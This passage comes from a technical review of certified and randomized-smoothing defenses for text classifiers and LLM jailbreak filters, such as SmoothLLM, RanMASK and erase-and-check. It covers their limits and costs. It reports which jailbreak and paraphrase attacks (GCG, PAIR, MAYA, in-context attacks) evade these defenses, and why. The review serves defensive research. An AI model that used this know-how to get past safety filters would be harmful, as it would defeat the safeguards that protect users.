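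| Erase-and-check | Up to d tokens added at the end | The harmful request appears word for word | The defender flags the prompt if the filter flags the request alone |
| SemanticSmooth | Any rewording | Nothing | None, only test results |

All the classifier and detector certificates limit the attacker to a number of edits or a list of allowed words. SAFER's synonym table is the only limit related to meaning, and it allows the same substitutes for a word regardless of the sentence around it. Real attackers can reword a text freely as long as it still serves their purpose.

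### One sentence and its neighbours

A natural paraphrase of the review "The film is too long, but the acting is superb" is "Although the movie drags on, its cast gives superb performances." Both have ten words and they differ at every position, so the Hamming distance is ten. The edit distance is also ten, because aligning the only shared words, "the" and "superb", removes four substitutions but adds two insertions and two deletions.

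No useful certificate has a radius large enough to include the paraphrase. At 90% masking, RanMASK leaves one of the ten words visible, and even a unanimous vote then certifies at most four replaced words. CERT-ED's limit at 90% deletion is six edits. A radius of ten would include the paraphrase, but also every other ten-word text, such as "Avoid this dull film, which has nothing to recommend it." The classifier would then have to give all ten-word reviews the same label.

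Some texts very close to the original have a different meaning. Replacing "superb" with "dreadful" is one substitution, and adding "not" before "superb" is one insertion. Either change removes the only praise in the review, so certifying the positive label against any single edit would guarantee the wrong label on both altered texts.

This is mainly a problem for short texts, since one "not" rarely reverses a review of 231 words, the average for IMDB. For long texts, the bigger problem is that the radius is tiny compared with ordinary rewording. In *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations*, Hoang, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) followed published testing guidelines that let attackers change up to 30% of the words in an AG News item (about 11 words in a typical item) and 10% in an IMDB review (about 23). RanMASK can certify at most six changed words at 90% masking,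 and its median radius on IMDB is two. In standard tests, even attacks that only swap single words can therefore go well outside the certified region.

A change of meaning inside the radius is less dangerous for a detector of harmful prompts. If an attacker edits a harmful request until it is harmless and the detector still flags it, that is a false alarm, but nothing harmful gets through. False alarms can still make a very large radius undesirable. Chen and colleagues point out that when a few words at the end of a harmful request tell the model not to answer it, it can be reasonable to treat the whole prompt as benign. Erase-and-check still has to flag that prompt if the added words are within its limit.

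### A limit set by meaning

Chen and colleagues turn this point into a formal limit. Let K be the smallest number of tokens whose information must be removed to make a request harmless. If a request is harmful only because it combines a certain action with a certain target, K may be 2. A harmless text then exists K changes away from the request. An ideal judge of meaning would change its verdict at that text, so the radius within which its verdict stays constant is at most K − 1.

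The limit applies only to a detector that agrees with the ideal judge on every text within its certified radius. A detector that keeps flagging requests after they have become harmless can have a larger radius.

Chen and colleagues estimated K themselves, once for each of 50 AdvBench requests, and K − 1 averaged 2.12 tokens. They did not collect independent estimates, so it is unclear how much the average depends on their judgment.

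The GPT-4o detector's average radius of 2.02 tokens is close to this limit, but individual requests may differ widely from the averages, since most certificates at 10% noise cover either one token or four. A four-token radius is within the limit only if K is at least 5, and the average K is about 3.1. Some of the detectors may therefore be too cautious on some requests and fall short of the limit on others.

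One tested system, in which GPT-4o repaired the masked copies before Llama 3 judged them, exceeded the limit even on average, with a mean radius of 2.76 tokens. Chen and colleagues explain that GPT-4o can reconstruct a harmful-looking request from its context after an attacker has changed the words that made it harmful. The certificate is still valid, but part of the radius comes from GPT-4o's predictions of the missing words.

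Such guesses can also affect innocent users. Suppose someone asks for a tutorial on making a cake. The noise hides "cake" in 10% of the copies. If GPT-4o filled that gap with "bomb" once in 2,000 tries, the harm score would be 0.00005, above the threshold of 0.000046, and the defender would flag the request.

Repairing noisy text can also remove a harmful meaning. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the existing diffusion language model they use for repair changed a request to "hack into" a corporate network into a request to "log into" one, which a detector would label safe.

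### A limit set by noise

Noise adds a limit of its own because it sometimes hides all K tokens. With masking at rate r, this happens in a fraction r^K of the copies. A detector that tracks meaning can't label those copies harmful, so its vote share p is at most 1 − r^K. Putting this value into the masking requirement, p − (1 − r^d) ≥ τ, gives

r^d − r^K ≥ τ.

For K = 3 and r = 0.1, the left side is 0.009 when the attacker changes two tokens and zero when the attacker changes three. The radius can therefore be two, or K − 1, at the threshold of 0.000046, but only one at a threshold of 0.01.

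Chen and colleagues make the same calculation for uniform replacement at a noise rate of 25% and get an average limit of 2.10 tokens, almost the same as the limit from meaning. To test longer inputs, they repeat each request up to five times. An attacker then has to remove the harmful meaning from every repetition, so K grows in proportion to the number of repetitions. The table gives averages in tokens, with Llama 3 as the detector.

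| Repetitions | Limit from meaning | Limit from noise | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.12 | 2.10 | 1.06 |
| 2 | 5.24 | 4.54 | 3.26 |
| 3 | 8.36 | 6.16 | 5.34 |
| 5 | 14.60 | 7.96 | 6.62 |

The certified radius stays within about 1.3 tokens of the noise limit, but the noise limit falls increasingly short of the limit from meaning. Chen and colleagues conclude that most of this growing shortfall comes from the smoothing model rather than the knapsack calculation.

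The low ceiling comes from the threshold, which caps the radius at seven tokens with masking, however clear the request is. Uniform replacement does only slightly better. The paper's explanation is that noise is more likely to remove the information needed to recognise a longer request, but its own formula implies the opposite. If K is 3, noise at a rate of 25% hits all three tokens in 1.6% of the copies. After five repetitions, it has to hit all 15 tokens, which happens in about one copy in a billion.

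Lengthening prompts by repetition also favours the certificates. A long jailbreak may wrap one short request in a story, and removing the same three tokens could still make it harmless. K would then stay at 3 even if the prompt grew to hundreds of words. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their test doesn't show how the certificates would work on naturally long prompts.

One suggestion is to measure changes by meaning instead of by tokens, and another is to use noise that spares the most important words. Both make robustness harder to prove. If the noise depends on the text, an attacker who edits the text can also change the noise. Chen and colleagues consider a practical certificate for such noise an open problem.

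### Attacks that reword phrases and whole requests

Hoang and colleagues tested SAFER and RanMASK against MAYA, an attack that paraphrases phrases and sentences as well as replacing single words. The table gives attack success rates in per cent on AG News for MAYA and three attacks that change individual words or characters, with BERT as the base classifier.

| Attack | No defence | SAFER | RanMASK |
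|---|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | 62.6 | 53.7 | 41.6 |
| TextFooler | 60.9 | 50.1 | 38.9 |
| BERT-Attack | 50.6 | 45.0 | 31.7 |
| MAYA | 94.8 | 82.0 | 78.0 |

RanMASK, masking 90% of the words, reduced the success rates of the three narrower attacks by about a third but MAYA's by only 18%. SAFER reduced all four rates by between 11% and 18%. A few of MAYA's successes may be paraphrases that changed the correct topic, but rewording a news item usually doesn't change its topic.

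These results show that protection against small edits carries over poorly to paraphrases, even on news topics, where RanMASK works better than it does on sentiment. They don't contradict the certificates, which never covered most of MAYA's changes.

SmoothLLM has a similar weakness against PAIR, which rewrites whole requests. Robey and colleagues report that SmoothLLM halved PAIR's success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4 and cut it by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5, but reduced the success rates of GCG and two other optimised-suffix attacks to nearly zero. Across four models, SmoothLLM reduced PAIR's success by 60%, compared with 32% for a perplexity filter.

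The factor of 29 is probably not typical. Robey and colleagues tried several noise rates and numbers of copies and reported the best combination. In Ji and colleagues' later tests on GPT-3.5, the reduction was just over twofold. The two teams also used different test conditions, so choosing the best combination may not explain the whole difference.

Noise can even help an attack. Chen and colleagues tested a defence that alters 25% of a prompt's tokens, repairs the text with the diffusion model and passes the result to a language model. Under an in-context attack, which relies on long, natural-looking text instead of a gibberish suffix, the defence cut Vicuna's refusal rate from 66% to 16% with random replacement and 30% with masking. Llama 3's refusal rate also fell, from 86% to 73% and 69% respectively, while Llama 2 refused every request with or without the defence. Under GCG, however,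 the same noise raised Vicuna's refusal rate from zero to 98%.

Chen and colleagues suggest that smoothing works by making unusual text more ordinary, which helps little against a prompt that already looks ordinary. This would explain why the noise didn't help, but not why it did harm. The noise may have removed words that would have triggered a refusal while leaving enough of the attack for it to work.

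The scoring may also exaggerate the harm, because the judge only checks for refusal phrases. If repair changes "hack into" to "log into", ordinary login instructions count as a successful attack.

### What a failed attack shows

Chen and colleagues' strong 20-token attack is white-box, meaning the attacker knows every part of the defence. With SmoothLLM, Vicuna still refused 62% of the requests, Llama 3 64% and Llama 2 68%. Chen and colleagues call these figures loose upper bounds on worst-case robustness.

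Chen and colleagues' attack improves a suffix step by step, so it has to measure whether each change helped. Random noise makes the same suffix look good on one trial and bad on the next. Against strongly randomised defences, the search did not reliably converge within 1,000 steps. Refusal rates were higher still with token masking or replacement, at 80% to 88%, but Chen and colleagues warn against concluding that those defences are safer than SmoothLLM, because the extra randomness may only have made the search harder.

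They also give direct evidence that the true robustness is lower. Adding a short, plain sentence that tells the model not to answer can change their masked detector's verdict on a harmful request to safe. This proves that a 20-token suffix can change the verdict. It is weaker evidence that a dangerous prompt can get through, because the altered prompt asks for a refusal, so the new verdict may be correct.

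Weak attacks can also make a defence look more robust than it is when no randomness is involved. Against a perplexity filter on Llama 3, a 100-step version of Chen and colleagues' attack succeeded 88.0% of the time. When they optimised the suffix against the language model but not the filter, the success rate was 8.0%, so a defender who ran only that version would have reported 92% robustness. The full attack, with up to 500 steps, succeeded 99.3% of the time.

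Hoang and colleagues' results for RanMASK vary almost as much. On AG News, its accuracy was 85.3% against an attack based on HotFlip that targeted the undefended model, 52.5% to 61.1% against the three word and character attacks, and 19.8% against MAYA. Each figure is an upper bound on the classifier's accuracy against an attacker who can choose among these attacks, and only the lowest is very informative.

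A defence's measured accuracy also depends on the attacker's query budget. Hoang and colleagues' own defence, AdvFooler, adds random noise inside the network instead of to the text. Its accuracy on AG News was 50.1% under TextBugger. When the attacker repeated queries to average out the noise, the usual query limit left too few to complete the search, and accuracy rose to 72.2%. With ten times the budget, accuracy fell to 40.5%.

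Adaptive attacks on SmoothLLM have improved only modestly since 2023, but they were tested on models from 2024 or earlier, so their success rates may be quite different on current models.

### The case for certifying small changes

Supporters of certification can accept all these results and still defend the method, because its purpose is to rule out one class of attacks completely. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, a certified radius of two words on a 40-word news item covers about two trillion altered texts, including every synonym and misspelling in the vocabulary at any two positions. Apart from sampling error, no future attack can find one of these texts that changes the classifier's prediction.

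A defender with a certificate also knows which changes it doesn't cover. If it covers up to two changed words, the defender can use other safeguards against larger changes. Chen and colleagues recommend combining their bounds with red teaming (deliberate attempts to break a system), monitoring, access controls and human oversight.

Robey and colleagues make a related argument about effort for SmoothLLM, which has no certificate of this kind. GCG needs about 90 minutes on a fast graphics processor to find one suffix, and a few random typos can then disable it. Most of the work therefore falls on the attacker, who would have to find suffixes that survive the noise.

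These arguments are strongest when the attacker has to stay close to the original text. A seller trying to get a banned product past a filter may have to keep its name and description recognisable, so small edits are an obvious choice. A jailbreaker has no original wording to preserve and can start again with a different prompt.

The arguments also depend on the assumption that small edits take less effort than paraphrases. That was more plausible when a good paraphrase required a person, but a language model can now write one in seconds. PAIR's designers say it needs about twenty queries, compared with roughly 256,000 for GCG. In Hoang and colleagues' tests against RanMASK, MAYA used an average of 201 queries per text, less than half as many as any of the three attacks limited to words and characters.

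## What smoothing costs in accuracy, refusals and computation

Smoothing is applied to every input, and most inputs come from people who aren't attacking the system. These people may get a wrong label, a refusal or a slow answer because the system processes damaged copies of their text. Heavier noise gives more protection because it makes the copies of an original and an altered text overlap more, but it also leaves less of the text intact for the base classifier to use.

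### Accuracy against overlap

Ye and colleagues measured both effects by varying K, the maximum number of substitutes for each word in SAFER. The table gives percentages for a convolutional network on IMDB film reviews. The gap is the share of reviews that the smoothed classifier labels correctly but can't certify.

| K | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.47 | 65.58 | 22.89 |
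| 50 | 88.48 | 77.32 | 11.16 |
| 100 | 88.09 | 81.16 | 6.93 |
| 250 | 84.83 | 79.98 | 4.85 |
| 1,000 | 67.54 | 65.13 | 2.41 |

The gap between ordinary and certified accuracy shrinks at every step because longer word lists overlap more. Up to K = 100, certified accuracy rises by 15.6 points while ordinary accuracy falls by only 0.4. Between K = 250 and K = 1,000, the gap shrinks by 2.4 points, but ordinary accuracy falls by 17.3.

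Certified accuracy is nearly the same at K = 20 and K = 1,000, but the classifier gets about one unmodified review in nine wrong at K = 20 and one in three at K = 1,000. A defender who tuned the system on certified accuracy alone would therefore have little reason to choose K = 20, even though ordinary users would see far fewer errors.

BERT loses less accuracy to smoothing. The undefended model was 91% accurate, and the smoothed one has a certified accuracy of 87.35%. Certified accuracy counts only correct labels, so the loss is at most about four points.

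In RanMASK, the masking rate serves the same purpose as K. Gietz and Kalita list RanMASK's results on AG News alongside those of MaskPure, which fills in the masked words before classification.

| Masking rate | RanMASK accuracy | RanMASK median radius, as published | MaskPure accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 96.2 | 1 | 96.2 |
| 50% | 95.7 | 1 | 95.4 |
| 60% | 95.7 | 2 | 94.0 |
| 70% | 94.5 | 2 | 93.1 |
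| 80% | 92.0 | 3 | not reported |
| 90% | 91.1 | 5 | not reported |

The published radii are probably all one word too high, but the differences between them are still correct. Increasing masking from 40% to 90% lowers accuracy by 5.1 points and adds four words to the radius. The last increase has the best trade-off, adding two words to the radius and lowering accuracy by 0.9 points.

Masking reduces accuracy more in sentiment classification than in news classification. On SST2, masking 70% or 80% of the words lowered RanMASK's accuracy by about ten points. Much of the difference arises because film-review sentences usually contain fewer clues to the label than news items do. If any one of k words would reveal the label, masking at rate r leaves at least one of them visible in a fraction 1 − r^k of the copies. At 80% masking, that is 20% of the copies for one clue, 67% for five and 89% for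 ten.

Drawing more copies doesn't help when most of them contain no clue, because the vote then settles on whatever the base classifier guesses without evidence. This could be especially bad for a rare class. Suppose 5% of messages are spam, and a typical spam message shows a clue in 40% of its masked copies. A classifier trained on masked text will learn to guess "not spam" when it sees no clue, since that guess is usually right. The vote then goes 60 to 40 against the correct label, and the smoothed classifier misses nearly every such message. Classifying a single masked copy of each would have caught 40% of them. Overall accuracy could still be 95%. IMDB and AG News have equal numbers of texts in each class, so results on them can't reveal this problem.

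### What SmoothLLM does to ordinary answers

Robey and colleagues tested SmoothLLM on PIQA, a set of two-choice questions about physical common sense. With patches, 5% noise and 20 copies, accuracy fell from 76.7% to 70.3% for Llama 2 and from 77.4% to 71.9% for Vicuna. With swaps, which stopped more GCG attacks than patches did, accuracy fell to 64.3% for Llama 2 and 66.1% for Vicuna. Guessing scores 50%, so patches removed about a quarter of Llama 2's advantage over guessing, and swaps removed nearly half.

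The results on two other benchmarks, OpenBookQA and ToxiGen, are less reassuring than Robey and colleagues suggest when they describe the defended and undefended scores as "particularly close". On OpenBookQA, a set of four-choice science questions, Llama 2 fell at the same settings from 33.8% to 24.8% with swaps and 25.6% with patches, about what guessing would score. On ToxiGen, where a model decides whether a statement is toxic, the undefended models scored only 51.6% and 52.9%, so their accuracy had little room to fall.

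Scores were lower with fewer copies. With swaps at 5% noise, Llama 2 scored 64.3% on PIQA with 20 copies and 55.1% with two, which is barely better than guessing, although two copies stop most GCG attacks for one extra query. Robey and colleagues attribute the improvement with more copies to a better estimate of the majority vote. In the published algorithm, though, the vote decides only whether to answer or refuse, and the user gets the answer to one noisy copy. The extra copies may instead have raised the score by outvoting stray refusals. Or the benchmark tests may have taken a vote over the answers themselves, in which case a user of the published algorithm would get the two-copy accuracy however many copies the defender drew.

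Instruction following suffers too, because noise can garble a word that the instruction depends on, such as "three" in a request for exactly three paragraphs. Robey and colleagues found that scores fell roughly linearly as the noise increased. In Ji and colleagues' later tests, SmoothLLM with swaps cut Vicuna's score for following stated constraints by more than half. Vicuna's PIQA score fell to 25.6%, well below the 50% expected from guessing between two answers, so many replies probably chose neither.

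The robustness and utility figures often come from different settings, which makes the trade-off look better than it is. The attack tests go up to 20% noise, but the question-answering tests stop at 5%. Both kinds of test cover ten copies with 5% noise. In that setting, GCG's success rate on Vicuna fell from 58% to 1%, and PIQA accuracy fell from 77.4% to 66.1% with swaps or 68.7% with patches. The perplexity filter stopped GCG equally well, and it passes every accepted prompt to the model unchanged. However, it can reject harmless prompts that look improbable, such as a pasted error log.

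### Answering the original prompt

In one variant of Robey and colleagues' defence, the model answers the original prompt after a favourable vote, which should avoid most of this loss. The voting threshold is (N − 1)/N, so with ten copies the vote is "jailbreak" only if all ten answers are jailbreaks. On the instruction-following benchmark, this variant matched the undefended model at every noise rate.

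As printed, though, the rule gives no protection. If the noise breaks a working suffix in even one copy, the attacker gets the answer to the original prompt. If the suffix survives in all ten copies, the attacker gets one of the ten jailbroken answers.

The appendix reports the opposite. On Vicuna, GCG's success rate was 58% without a defence, 1% with standard SmoothLLM and 0% with the variant. For PAIR, the rates were 82%, 47% and 43%. The appendix repeats the rule unchanged and doesn't explain how it could produce these figures.

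The software may have scored the vote rather than the answer it returned. The low rates would then measure how rarely all ten copies jailbreak the model, and the attacker would still receive the harmful answer. Alternatively, the software may reverse the printed rule and answer the original prompt only if all ten noisy copies get an answer, which would stop the attacks. The instruction-following scores don't distinguish the two explanations, because either rule can send harmless prompts to the unperturbed branch, depending on how the judge marks a harmless answer.

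The reversed rule is sensible, but it would increase refusals. Suppose noise makes the model refuse a harmless question in 5% of copies, independently. Standard SmoothLLM with ten copies would refuse the question about 0.006% of the time, because the model would have to refuse at least five copies. With two copies, it would refuse 10% of the time, since a tie counts as a refusal. A rule that requires the model to answer all ten copies would refuse 40% of the time.

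The chance that a model refuses a single perturbed copy depends on the question. PIQA and OpenBookQA consist mostly of everyday and school topics, so they are a poor test of refusals on questions such as "How do I kill a Python process?", where a typo in "Python" or "process" removes the context that makes "kill" harmless.

### The cost of answering and the cost of certifying

A system needs far fewer copies to choose a label than to prove that the label is safe.

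| System | Copies to answer | Copies to certify |
|---|---|---|
| RanMASK | 100 in the attack tests | 6,000 |
| SmoothLLM | 2 to 20 | No certificate from a measured vote |
| Smoothed harm detector | About 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Erase-and-check, suffixes of up to 20 tokens | 21 | No extra copies |

Instead of certifying every live input, a defender can certify a test set once to measure the system's robustness, then classify live inputs with small votes. The guarantee carries over to the small votes only if the certified vote share is above one half by some margin. If the certificate guarantees only that the correct label's true vote share stays above one half, a vote over 100 copies could be wrong about half the time on the worst text the attacker is allowed to send. Certifying a share of at least 0.6 lowers that chance to about 3%, but it also reduces the certified radius.

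The harm detector loses this advantage because its very low threshold requires about 100,000 copies of each prompt, and each copy goes through both a repair model and the detector.

Certification also required a lot of computation. At a million copies per prompt, Chen and colleagues needed about two weeks on eight H800 graphics processors to run the full set of tests. When they recalculated six configurations as if they had drawn only 100,000 copies, the mean radius stayed at 1.64 tokens for masking and 1.63 for uniform replacement. With 10,000 copies, it fell to 1.39 and 1.37.

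The drop comes from the four-token certificates, which require a harm score of at least 0.999946 at 10% noise. If all 100,000 copies agree, the score is proven to be at least 0.999954, which is just enough. If all 10,000 agree, the proven minimum is only 0.99954. The recalculation kept each prompt's observed detection rate fixed, so a real run with fewer copies would vary more.

SmoothLLM needs little computation by comparison. On an A100 graphics processor, Vicuna took 3.7 seconds per prompt with two swapped copies and 4.2 seconds with ten. Llama 2, on a slower processor, took 3.3 and 4.4 seconds. The time rises slowly, probably because the processor handles the copies in parallel. Robey and colleagues don't give a time for the undefended models, so the total delay SmoothLLM adds is unknown.

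Even when latency is low, a customer who pays by the token pays for all ten answers, and a busy server that runs ten copies for one user has less capacity for other users. SmoothLLM also can't show its answer word by word, because the judge runs only on finished answers. RESTA avoids most of this by voting only on the first 20 tokens. For a 500-token answer with ten copies, it generates about 680 tokens, compared with 5,000 for SmoothLLM.

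The judge may double the computation. A search for refusal phrases takes almost no computation, but it works badly on fluent attacks. Robey and colleagues used Llama Guard, a language model that classifies unsafe text, as the judge in the PAIR tests and GPT-4 for two other attacks. When the judge is a language model, ten copies require 20 model calls. SemanticSmooth also uses a model to rewrite each copy, so ten copies would take 30.

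GCG uses 256,000 queries to optimise each suffix, far more than SmoothLLM uses per prompt, but SmoothLLM adds queries to every prompt, not just attacks. With ten copies, the defender makes nine extra queries per prompt. These add up to more than the attackers' total unless at least one prompt in about 28,000 contains a newly optimised suffix. PAIR needs about 20 queries per attack, so nearly half of all prompts would have to be attacks before the attackers used more queries than the defender added.

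RanMASK also requires training, which SmoothLLM does not. Gietz and Kalita point out that RanMASK needs a new classifier for each dataset and masking rate, so a defender can't raise the rate without retraining when attacks become more common.

### Inputs where one character matters

Average scores hide large differences between kinds of input. A reader can usually recover a misspelled word from its context, but not a missing digit. If SmoothLLM swaps 5% of the characters in a 100-character arithmetic problem containing six digits, all six survive in 73% of the copies. At 10% noise, they survive in 52%. SmoothLLM draws each replacement from a set of 100 characters, only ten of which are digits, so the damage is usually visible. But about one in eleven swapped digits becomes a different digit, and the model may then give the right answer to the altered problem instead of the original.

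Code is even more fragile. In a 2,000-character program, 5% noise alters 100 characters. If a user asks why the program crashes, the model would receive copies with dozens of new errors, and nothing in a copy would distinguish these from the original bug. Voting on whether to refuse doesn't fix this, because every answer comes from a damaged copy.

Length alone is less of a problem. A long news article repeats its topic many times, so a classifier can lose most of the words and still label it correctly. Exact details don't benefit from this repetition. A ten-character reference number in a long contract survives 5% noise about 60% of the time, regardless of the contract's length. Long inputs also require more computation, since masked copies are as long as the original. Deletion requires less, because at a 90% rate each copy has only a tenth of the words.

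### What training, repair and adaptive noise recover

Training the base classifier on noised text teaches it to classify from fragments, and part of the measured accuracy loss depends on how well it learns to do this. When Huang and colleagues retrained RanMASK on AG News at 80% masking, its accuracy was 93.9%, almost two points higher than in the table above.

A defender who can't retrain the classifier can repair the masked copies instead. MaskPure uses an ordinary BERT classifier that scores 95.9% on untouched news items. With repaired copies, it scored 96.2% at 40% masking, 94.0% at 60% and 93.1% at 70%. RanMASK scored about 1.5 points higher at 60% and 70%, but it used RoBERTa, often a stronger model than BERT, so the comparison doesn't show that retraining beats repair. On IMDB, Gietz and Kalita masked 30% of the words and got between 91% and 94%, close to the undefended 92.7%, though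 they tested only 100 reviews.

A repair model makes masked text readable again, but it can't recover all the information that masking removed. It can fill the gap in "the stock ___ fell" with "market" because the surrounding words make that the likely choice. When a reviewer's adjective is masked and two would fit, the model may pick the wrong one, and a fluent wrong word may mislead the classifier more than an obvious gap would.

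Noise that adapts to the input can recover more of the lost performance. SemanticSmooth's learned choice of rewrite lowered Vicuna's AlpacaEval score by only 2.5 points, but the method has no certificate. AdaptDel keeps its certificate because its deletion rate depends only on the length of the text, which means it may still delete the one digit or adjective that matters.

Hoang and colleagues argue against adding noise to the text, because changing a single word can shift a prediction a long way, which leaves a defender little control over how much harm the noise does. Their method, AdvFooler, instead adds small Gaussian noise between the layers of the network, and it needs only one pass and no special training. They report a negligible loss of accuracy. The noise confuses attackers who query the model repeatedly, but it gives no certificate.

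Newer language models may lose less than these figures suggest. Hase and colleagues (2025) and Cheng and colleagues (2026) still measured utility on models such as Vicuna and Llama 3. A more capable model may read misspelled prose with little trouble, but it still could not recover a digit missing from an arithmetic problem.
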